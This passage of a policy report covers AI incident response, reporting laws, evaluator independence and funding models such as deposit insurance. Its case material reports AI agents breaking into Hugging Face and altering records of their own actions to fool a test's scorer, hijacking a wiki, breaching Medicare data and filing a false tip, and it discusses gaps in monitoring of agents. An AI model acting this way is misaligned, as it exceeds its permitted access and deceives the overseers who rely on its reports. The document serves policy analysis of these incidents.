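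Investigators were easier to find at short notice. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, and asked two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study its agents' behaviour. By 26 August, METR and Redwood had published a 91-page analysis based on about 1,300 agent transcripts. They could do this because OpenAI had kept the transcripts and agreed to share them. But OpenAI asked the two organisations to look only at 7–13 July, which left out the earlier warning signs. After the attack, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said that the company refused to answer, according to Fortune (2026).

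Whoever had to clean up mostly bore the costs. Hugging Face's staff did the emergency work on its own systems, and Australian taxpayers are funding a taskforce and a rapid review by government agencies. A developer that doesn't pay these costs has less reason to spend money on preventing incidents.

### Laws that require reports

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Fortune gives the deadlines as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents, but these come from a voluntary code of practice, not the Act. They start when the company learns of its model's involvement.

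A 15-day deadline would have helped only a little in these cases. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach 15 days after 12 August, the notice would have arrived on day 69 instead of day 83. Anthropic's nine-day delay in Philadelphia would have been within the deadline. The victim also learns nothing from a report to Brussels unless somebody there passes it on.

The Commission has confirmed that it received an incident report from OpenAI about a German wiki that the company's agents had hijacked, but it wouldn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline. The AI Office can demand documents from a company and evaluate its model, which gives it much more power to investigate than the US centre has. But it has no emergency team to send to a hospital whose systems an agent has entered. That job belongs to the member states' cyber agencies.

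California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

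The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. The Medicare breach and the false tip injured nobody. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might qualify, since the agents altered records of their own actions to fool the test's automatic scorer, but a lawyer could argue that cheating on a test doesn't show such a risk.

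California's Office of Emergency Services coordinates the response to fires and earthquakes and houses the state's cybersecurity centre, so it is better placed to act than most recipients would be. But its job under SB 53 is to set up a way to receive reports and, from 2027, to publish an anonymised summary each year. The law does not require the office to investigate, and it appropriates no money for an AI team. To respond to a report, the office would have to borrow people from its other work.

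### The US cybersecurity agency

The White House included a short passage on AI incident response in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. It told NIST and the US centre to work with industry on adding AI to the standards and equipment of existing incident-response teams. It also called for changes to the playbooks that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack, so that their security chiefs would consult AI officials. Finally, it called for a new centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings about AI threats, but it attached no money to any of these measures.

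The playbooks belong to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency whose contract for the catalogue of software flaws nearly lapsed in 2025. CISA is the closest thing the United States has to a national team for AI incidents that involve computer intrusions. Its budget was about $3 billion when the second Trump administration began, and very little of its work is specifically about AI.

Sources disagree about how much the White House wants to cut for fiscal 2027. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* puts the cut at about $707 million, nearly a quarter of that $3 billion. MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts* gives $385 million and about 867 jobs. Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, give $700 million and say it could require 900 more layoffs. The job losses nearly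 match, so the sources are probably describing the same proposal measured against different starting budgets.

Congress may well refuse. The White House sought a cut of roughly $490 million for the previous year, and resistance in Congress reduced it to between $130 million and $300 million. In early December 2026, lawmakers still hadn't agreed on overall spending totals for fiscal 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

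More than a third of CISA's workforce had left by the end of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary said the agency probably needed about 600 more people and hiring them could take a year. By September about 250 candidates were waiting for security clearance. The White House has since announced that CISA has added more than 200 people and expects over 400 more, but the White House's own budget proposal would eliminate more posts than that.

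Standing capacity is hard to buy during a crisis. A government can lay people off in weeks, but rehiring takes far longer, and CISA had to waive its own hiring limits to move even this fast. A Virginia congressman warned that officials who had publicly attacked the agency would also have trouble persuading people to come back.

The budget document justifies the cuts by accusing CISA of censorship, because of its past work on misinformation, and of duplicating other programmes, not by arguing that cyberattacks are rare. Bennie Thompson, a senior House Democrat, replied that the agency was spending $2 million on misinformation work in 2023, which is less than 0.3% of the proposed $707 million cut. The proposal would also close the offices that deal with states and private companies. Those offices matter a lot for incident response, because CISA doesn't run the water plants and hospitals it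 has to warn.

Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead the agency, told senators in November that he didn't necessarily believe more money meant more security. He promised to look for gaps first and, if he found them, ask for money. This is a sound way to set a budget, but a nominee also has a reason not to contradict the president who chose him.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Donald Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and works with the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. All four have other full-time jobs, and the announcement mentioned no budget or staff.

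The force works more like a committee than an emergency service. It has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the federal government, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Its deadline would therefore fall around the start of February 2027. At its first meeting, it asked a council of outside science advisers to study three areas of risk, including control of models.

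The force has also told companies that reporting and fixing incidents is a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* relays an Axios account and notes that it specified no penalty and no way to check compliance. The announcement came after Anthropic disclosed that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website, none of which the department processed.

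Companies may comply anyway, because they have good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the White House and because one of the force's leaders runs an agency that can sue them for deceptive practices. Scott Kupor, the force's vice chair, said it was considering how the government could check companies' safety claims itself, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. So far it has left that checking to the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

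If an AI agent were loose in a power company's network today, the force could convene a meeting, but the utility's own staff, a contractor and any staff CISA could spare would do the rest of the work. Nobody has published a figure for how many of those people know how to investigate an AI model.

### The Chemical Safety Board

The United States already has a body that investigates rare industrial disasters, the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board. It sends investigators to explosions and toxic releases, works out the causes and recommends changes. The board can demand evidence, but it can't fine anyone or issue safety regulations. It has around 50 staff and a budget of about $14 million a year, slightly more than the US centre for testing AI has received.

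Congress created the board in 1990, but it didn't open until 1998 because it had no funding for most of that time. The law also required the board to make companies report serious accidents, but the board issued that rule only in 2020, after campaigners sued and a judge ordered it to. Companies must now report within eight hours any accidental release that causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. That is far quicker than 15 days, although an explosion is also much easier to notice than an agent reading files.

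Trump's first-term budgets repeatedly proposed closing the board, starting with fiscal 2018, and his fiscal 2026 request did so again. The White House argued that the board duplicated work at the environmental and workplace safety agencies, and that it recommended policies it had no power to enforce.

Congress has kept funding the board, partly because ending it would take a visible decision. A president's budget is only a request, and the board has its own line in the spending law. The board also has few opponents. The chemical industry's main trade association and the unions whose members work in the plants have both supported it, and companies have less to fear from an investigator that can't fine them. Its budget is also only $14 million, so abolishing it would save very little.

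The board is unusually good at showing the public what it does. It publishes animated reconstructions of accidents, which engineers use for training and many people outside the industry watch out of interest. A ten-minute film about why a refinery exploded should help counter the visibility effect, though no one has measured how much such films have helped the board's budget.

The board has struggled more than its steady funding suggests. In 2020 only one of its five seats was filled, and it built up a backlog of unfinished investigations that it didn't clear until about the end of 2023. Its inspector general warned that the proposals to close the board made it harder to attract and keep staff. Congress's decision to keep the board open also doesn't prove that it prevents enough accidents to justify its cost.

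### A separate body or more skills in existing teams?

The simplest argument against a new AI emergency service is that the 2026 incidents mostly looked like ordinary cyber incidents. An intruder got into a server, and security staff had to find the hole and close it. Hugging Face's security team managed this without knowing whose agents they were fighting. A new agency would have had to learn Hugging Face's systems before it could help, and its staff might have little to do in a year without incidents.

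A rough calculation also counts against it. The numbers are invented, except that the budget is the same as the Chemical Safety Board's. Suppose a standing team costs $14 million a year and ends each serious incident ten days sooner, and that such an incident happens once every five years. The team pays for itself through speed only if the harm would otherwise grow by *h* a day, where

$$\frac{1}{5} \times 10 \times h = \$14\text{ million}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = \$7\text{ million}$$

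An agent spreading through a hospital network could easily do that much harm, but the Medicare breach did far less, even over 83 days. The case for a separate team to fight AI emergencies therefore depends on incidents worse than any of these three.

Existing security teams can establish how an agent got in, but not necessarily why it tried, or whether other copies of the same model are doing the same thing elsewhere. Answering those questions requires reading the model's recorded reasoning and retesting the model under different conditions. METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could trick it. The press had widely assumed that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, but they already had a way to produce answers. To prevent a repeat, a developer would need to know the agents' aim, which an ordinary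 analysis of the break-in could have missed.

The work is probably best divided by step. Detection, triage and containment belong with the companies and the existing cyber teams, which need training in AI and a direct contact at each developer. Investigation is less urgent and needs more independence, so it suits a small separate body better. That body could hire specialists for each case, as OpenAI did, but it would choose the scope itself and have a legal right to the records. That right would matter more than a larger staff. Without it, the public learns about an incident only if the company agrees, which is least likely when the findings are most embarrassing.

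The US centre or CISA might investigate just as well as a separate body without the cost of a new headquarters, since both already employ people with some of the right skills. But the centre depends on companies' goodwill for early access to their models, which might make it reluctant to publish a damning report. CISA's experience shows the danger of putting a small team inside a large agency, where incident responders can lose their jobs because of a fight over election work. A separate body has its own budget line, so cuts to it are harder to hide, although a president can target it more easily.

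Whether a separate investigator would have enough work depends on how many incidents there are. The Chemical Safety Board always has work because the United States has serious chemical accidents every year. OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September 2026 alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), and Anthropic published several more in October. Most were too minor for a full investigation, but at that rate a dozen investigators would have enough work. If the companies fix the problem and the number falls, Congress could reduce the staff and keep the legal power to obtain records, which costs very little.

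## Can AI companies be relied on to fund their own safety checks?

AI companies do much of the testing of their own models, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and they can easily afford it. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). At that rate, it takes in as much as the US centre's yearly budget in less than three hours. But a company may have good commercial reasons to check less than the public would want, and outsiders would struggle to notice if it cut back.

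### What a safety check is worth to the company

The invented test in the earlier example cost $12 million and averted $20 million of expected harm. It was worth doing for a government that cared about all of that harm. A company that paid for the same test would bear some of the harm itself, through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. The rest would fall on people who have no dealings with it, such as the owner of a server that its agent breaks into. If the company bears a share *s* of the harm, and the delay caused by testing costs it *D*, the test pays only when

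$$s \times \$20\text{ million} > \$12\text{ million} + D$$

If the test causes no delay, it is worth running for the company only if *s*, the share of the harm the company bears, is more than 60%. A company that bore 30% would value the test at $6 million and skip it, and the country would lose a net benefit of $8 million. If the test also delayed the release by a day and cost $4 million in sales, the company would have to bear more than 80% of the harm.

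Many of the sales a company loses by waiting would go to a rival, so the loss to the country is much smaller than the loss to the company. If every company had to wait, each would lose less. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, concludes that the company won't slow its development alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. Still, competition doesn't always prevent delays. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

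A company has less incentive to look for flaws than to fix the ones it knows about. Suppose the test finds the flaw that would do $10 billion of harm, and repairing it costs $100 million. The repair is worth the money if the company would bear more than 1% of the harm. A company that would never pay for the search might still repair a flaw found by someone else, which may be why the UK institute gets results without any legal power. Real findings are seldom so clear, though. If the flaw had only a 1% chance of causing the $10 billion of harm, the repair would be worth the money only if the company bore all of the harm.

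Shareholders also can't lose more than the company is worth, so they have the weakest incentive to prevent the largest harms. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that 847 million shares, at an assumed price of $74 each, will make up just under 5% of the company, which implies a total value of about $1.25 trillion. If Anthropic caused a disaster as costly as Covid-19 was for the United States, about $16 trillion, its shareholders would bear at most about 8% of the cost, and after a big enough catastrophe nobody would be left to sue.

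### Pressure from outside and from staff

A successful lawsuit makes a company bear more of the harm it causes. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A large award could change a company's behaviour more than the penalties in California's reporting law, which are capped at $1 million per violation, or about 16 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. But a victim has to know whom to sue, and Hugging Face at first did not know whose agents had attacked it.

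Customers can demand tests before they let an agent into their systems, and Anthropic has more than 1,900 customers that each brought in at least $1 million in revenue over a year. However, customers have the most reason to ask about harm to themselves. A bank will want to know whether a model might leak its accounts, but has less reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger make a weapon. Anthropic also says demand exceeds its computing capacity, so it could probably replace a customer who left.

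Insurers could help by charging lower premiums to companies that test their systems well, which would turn a rare future loss into a visible yearly expense. But to set premiums, insurers need some idea of how often disasters happen and how bad they are, and there is no record of losses from AI catastrophes. Insurers also cap payouts, so the largest harms would stay uninsured.

It is unclear whether investors would push for more safety checks or fewer. Mint counts 88 risk factors over 93 pages of Anthropic's prospectus, and the first is that the company's models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Such warnings mainly protect a company from shareholders who might later complain that they weren't warned. Investors who take the warnings seriously can sell, but they can't easily change Anthropic's policy, because the founders control 50.1% of the vote on most matters.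 Investors also profit when a model comes out sooner.

Staff may have more influence, since experienced AI researchers are hard to replace. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes one of the three, Jasmine Wang, as saying that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that this was 8–10% of employees at the leading companies. They addressed the government rather than their employers, which makes sense if they think no company can slow down alone. Staff can also resign, but resignations from an OpenAI team in 2024 didn't stop the company from disbanding it.

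### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that point. Safety researchers need computing power because they learn about models by training and running them.

Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* describes the promise as 20% of OpenAI's total computing. That would have been far more generous than 20% of a fixed amount, which becomes a smaller share as total computing grows. Anthropic's spending on computing, for example, nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If OpenAI's computing had grown at that pace, 20% of the original amount would have been about 5% of the total after a year and 1.4% after two.

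The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike said the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He didn't say how much computing the team had received, and heads of research teams generally want more than they get. But within days OpenAI closed the team, less than a year after founding it, and said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. OpenAI had promised the team a share of its computing, but nobody outside the company could make it keep that promise.

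OpenAI reorganised its other safety work in a similar way. A separate Preparedness team, founded in December 2023, tracked catastrophic risks such as AI helping people make biological weapons. OpenAI moved the team's first head to other work in July 2024, and the second stepped down in early 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. By April 2025 the company had spread the work across several teams and put a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, in charge of governance. It also published a new version of its framework for handling these risks.

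Since then OpenAI has given more outsiders access, and in October 2026 it said it was investing "significant resources" in ensuring that its models can still be monitored, but it gave no figure. Spreading safety staff across a company can work well, because staff who work beside the engineers training a model hear about problems sooner, but it also leaves no single safety budget to compare with the company's promises.

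### What companies disclose about spending

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, gives far more financial detail than the company usually provides. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Of this, $2.38 billion went on serving paying customers, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use.

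Nobody can work out from these figures how much computing went to safety. Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides that resource between training, research and serving customers. Safety research presumably falls mostly under research and development, one of the company's three main categories of cost. Safety would have received $59 million in six months if it took 1% of the $5.93 billion, and $593 million if it took 10%. Both amounts fit the published figures, and even the lower one is nearly six times what the US centre gets in a year. OpenAI has also filed to sell shares, but confidentially.

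Even a company acting in good faith might find it hard to calculate how much it spends on safety. Training that stops an agent from deleting a customer's files makes the agent both safer and easier to sell. Testing whether a model can break into computers measures a danger, but the results also interest customers who want to protect their own networks. If a law required companies to report safety spending, they could relabel a good deal of ordinary work as safety work.

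Without a published figure for safety spending, though, outsiders can't see a cut coming. When the White House proposed to shrink CISA, members of Congress could read the proposal and object before anyone lost a job. An AI company can move ten people to another project or cut testing from six weeks to two, and the public may find out only after an incident. It is also impossible to estimate what an additional dollar of safety spending would achieve without knowing roughly how much the company spends now. The number of staff and computing hours used to test a named model before release would be easier to define than total safety spending, and harder to inflate.

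### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. The two-page document describes four layers of controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the president's task force on 3 December, as CNA and Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

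| Layer | Who does the work | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on what models can do and how they behave | The company's engineers | A plan by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| A team that checks whether the controls work | The company's staff | The team in place by 31 December |
| An outside auditor or evaluator | An organisation the company hires | The auditor hired by 31 December, with no date for finishing an audit |
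| Oversight by an independent committee | Members of the company's board | The companies "will aim" to hold a review meeting by 31 January |

The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The government doesn't appoint the auditors or set a common method of testing, so each company chooses its own auditors, and the companies will meet to agree on standards. The auditors report to the board committee, which is responsible for making sure the company fixes the problems they find.

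The companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and an auditor can't easily fail a company against a standard that doesn't exist yet. An auditor could help write the standard, but would then be partly checking its own work.

The Accord may still have had some effect. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors and said the agreements supported its commitments under the Accord. But KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators more access, after Anthropic made a similar promise. The Accord came 17 days later. At OpenAI and Anthropic, it probably added dates and publicity to what they already intended to do.

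### Who pays the evaluators

METR, the non-profit group that helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals. The UK institute also funds it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and bars donations from employees of the leading ones. Its rules used to be looser. Elizabeth Barnes of METR wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that the group was open to donations from individual employees, other than senior decision-makers, if these donations made up less than half of its funding.

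This independence makes it harder for METR to hire. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited its hiring to some degree, because AI companies were offering the same researchers such high pay.

METR also depends on the companies for free use of their models, which it calls significant but doesn't put a value on. If each of the 25 technical staff it lists used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher, at $2,400 a day, the total would be worth $15 million a year at list prices, more than the US centre's appropriation. A donor would have to replace much of that if a company closed METR's account.

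Other evaluators do accept payment. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers all outside assessors money or free use of its models, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. Keeping payment separate from results is sensible, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient. A compulsory charge on the industry, paid to a body that chooses the evaluators, could remove that reason.

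Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, is a harder case. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but the public shouldn't treat it as an audit.

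### Who decides what evaluators see

An evaluator with its own money still needs the company's permission to examine an unreleased model. Contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing research, and made the terms of the agreement confidential.

The terms have improved since then. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and private information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies had no right to approve the final text, but each could withdraw without a public announcement. METR wrote that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR was unusually frank in admitting that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement.

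Companies' right to withdraw from an assessment without public notice could make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 assessments would reveal a serious problem, and companies withdraw from half of those 20. Readers would then see 90 reports, 10 of which describe a serious problem, so the rate would appear to be 11% instead of 20%. There is no sign that any company withdrew from METR's pilot, but the terms would have kept a withdrawal hidden.

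In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported gaps in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and OpenAI widened its monitoring. The review led to repairs even though each group sent only one researcher for three weeks. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes invite criticism and act on it. However, the two groups had not verified the repairs, and OpenAI was already expanding the system while they worked, so not all of the change resulted from their review.

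Two of OpenAI's newer agreements give evaluators more freedom to describe the limits on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions for a six-week study of how the company tests its models' behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.

| Assessment | What the company controls | What the evaluators can do |
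|---|---|---|
| METR, four companies, early 2026 | Redactions, and whether to leave quietly | Publish without the companies' approval |
| METR and Redwood, OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Redactions, which the evaluators may not disclose | Publish a broad summary of a 61-page report |
| Apollo Research, OpenAI, from November 2026 | Which staff the team may talk to freely, and requests for redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable | Explain publicly how the limits affected the conclusions |
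| Transluce, OpenAI, from December 2026 | Which Transluce staff take part and what they see | Publish a list of what they asked for and what OpenAI refused |

Transluce isn't accepting payment for its study, though OpenAI will pay for the computing. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which could include the models outsiders most want to know about. A committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation will receive the full version of the study.

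Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its own access isn't comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

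Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors examine. Mother Jones' publisher is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the argument. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that companies worry evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. This worry is legitimate and justifies security checks and some redactions, but it is a weaker reason to let the company choose which employees an evaluator may interview.

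### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it added that the breach went beyond what they had described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It said it generally keeps employment matters private and gave no details.

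The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. In an open letter, the three said they had coordinated with board members and senior executives when dealing with outsiders, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

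Outsiders can't settle the matter from the researchers' accounts of their own conduct, and OpenAI hasn't said publicly what else it found. Korbak feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far. In November, OpenAI announced METR as one of four assessors, though with narrower access than METR had proposed.

OpenAI has a written policy against retaliation. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026), AIWI, a group that urges AI companies to publish their whistleblowing rules, called this policy the most comprehensive among the leading companies. But even if OpenAI was right about all three researchers, colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure what they are allowed to say to an evaluator. Under the new arrangement with Apollo Research, if an employee who isn't on the approved list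 approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. An employee worried about keeping their job might reasonably decide not to approach the assessors.

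## Which funding arrangements survive quiet years?

Evaluators who take no money from AI companies depend on donors or on a legislature's yearly vote. Governments have tried to make funding for other kinds of protection steadier by charging the industry, fixing budgets for several years, establishing agencies by law, and setting up funds outside the ordinary budget. Most of these arrangements have been through both quiet years and crises.

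### Deposit insurance

When a US bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays its customers, generally up to $250,000 each. The money comes from a fund financed by a levy on banks, so Congress doesn't vote on it every year. The FDIC judges the fund's size by its reserve ratio, the fund's balance divided by insured deposits.

From 1996 to 2006, the law barred the FDIC from charging premiums to healthy, highly rated banks as long as its insurance fund equaled at least 1.25% of insured deposits. *Deposit Insurance*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the 2008 crisis, reports that at least 90% of banks paid nothing at any given time, even though the industry was prosperous. Insured deposits grew faster than the fund, so the ratio fell from 1.33% to 1.21%.

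In 2006 Congress let the FDIC charge every bank again. But the same law gave credits to banks that had helped rebuild the fund in the 1990s, which cancelled much of the new income. It also required refunds if the fund exceeded 1.35% of insured deposits. No bank failed in 2005 or 2006, and only three failed in 2007. The fund ended that year at 1.22% of insured deposits.

Then 25 banks failed in 2008 and 140 in 2009. The FDIC's deposit insurance fund fell from $52.8 billion in March 2008 to minus $20.9 billion at the end of 2009, and it stayed below zero for seven quarters. The FDIC raised its rates and then imposed a special charge of $5.5 billion, in a quarter when banks as a group lost $3.7 billion. In December 2009 it made banks prepay their charges through the end of 2012, which brought in $45.7 billion.

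The FDIC never ran out of cash to pay insured depositors. Its insurance fund had a negative balance because the agency had set aside $44 billion for failures it still expected, and it could also have borrowed from the Treasury. But banks had paid the least into the fund when they could best afford to pay, a pattern that FDIC (2010) found going back to 1950.

The ten-year payment holiday is an obvious culprit, but it did less direct damage than one might think. The ratio fell by 0.12 percentage points over that decade, which on the deposits of early 2008 comes to about $5 billion. The low target mattered more. A balance of $52.8 billion at a ratio of 1.19% implies insured deposits of about $4.4 trillion. If the ratio had been 2%, the fund would have held

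$$0.02 \times \frac{\$52.8\text{ billion}}{0.0119} \approx \$89\text{ billion}$$

The same fall of $73.7 billion would then have left it about $15 billion in credit.

The FDIC reached a similar conclusion by simulating the fund from 1950 to 2010. Moderate, steady charges would have kept the balance positive through both banking crises in that period, but only if the ratio had been above 2% before each one. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 raised the minimum target to 1.35%, abolished the upper limit and let the FDIC withhold refunds. The agency then adopted 2% as its long-term target and suspended refunds indefinitely.

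### The argument over charges in 2026

The fund's ratio still hasn't reached 2%. It fell below the legal minimum in 2020, and the FDIC raised its rates by two basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) from 2023. By the third quarter of 2026 the ratio had recovered to 1.50%, according to Foster's *FDIC says insured banks earned $84.8 billion in the third quarter*.

In June, with the ratio above the minimum but well short of the target, the FDIC proposed to cut its charges. The cut would save banks an estimated $4 billion a year (ABA Banking Journal, *FDIC proposes to adjust assessment methodologies, rate schedules*, 2026), roughly a third of their bill (Hill, *FDIC Calls For Narrower Resolution Plans, Assessment Cuts*, 2026). It would fully reverse the 2023 increase for small banks. Summers, a risk specialist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, estimates that established community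 banks would pay $1.1 billion a year instead of $1.6 billion.

The Times Leader editorial *Americans rely on deposit insurance. Now is the time to fortify it* argues that banks are making record profits and can easily afford the current rates, which would fall automatically once the reserve ratio passed 2%. *Is the FDIC's 2% Designated Reserve Ratio still the right target?* (Mitchell and Kleinpaste, 2026), written for the American Bankers Association, argues instead that the 2% target should be recalculated. The FDIC's simulation used the losses it expected during the crisis, and actual losses were materially smaller.

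The bankers have a point if the fund exists only to pay depositors, because actual losses determine how much cash that takes. But the FDIC also wanted to keep the published balance above zero so that the public wouldn't doubt its ability to pay, and that balance depends on the losses officials expect in the middle of a crisis. The proposed cut is much milder than the 1996 holiday, since every bank would still pay something.

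The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, will also cut its main rates by 25% for 2027, according to Newsroom America's *OCC to Cut Bank Assessment Rates by 25 Percent for 2027* (2026). The agency says its surplus had outgrown its needs, which is a good reason to charge less. Neither agency needs a vote in Congress to cut its rates. A levy therefore protects a budget from legislators, but regulators still set the rate, and they hear about it mostly from the companies that pay it.

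Deposit insurance can also raise its money late, because a rescue fund needs only cash. The FDIC collected $45.7 billion in the middle of the crisis to make up for the years when it had charged banks little. Testing an AI model after it has done damage is too late to prevent that damage, so a levy for AI safety evaluation would have to raise enough in the quiet years.

### Nuclear regulator fees

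The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges companies by the hour for licensing and inspections, and it divides most of its remaining costs among licence holders as annual fees. Its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets out a budget of $971.5 million, of which fees cover $818.8 million, or 84%. Annual fees make up more than three-quarters of the fee revenue.

Congress still decides how much the commission may spend, and the commission then sets its fees to match. The fees also don't protect its staffing from White House decisions. The commission expected to have about 121 fewer people working directly on its mission in 2026, mainly because of the administration's resignation scheme, even though its budget rose by $27.4 million. Its hourly rate rose from $318 to $337, largely because fewer staff now share the overheads. It is also capping the fees for some reviews,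 following an executive order. Applicants will know the cost in advance, but the fee for an unusually hard review will no longer cover the work.

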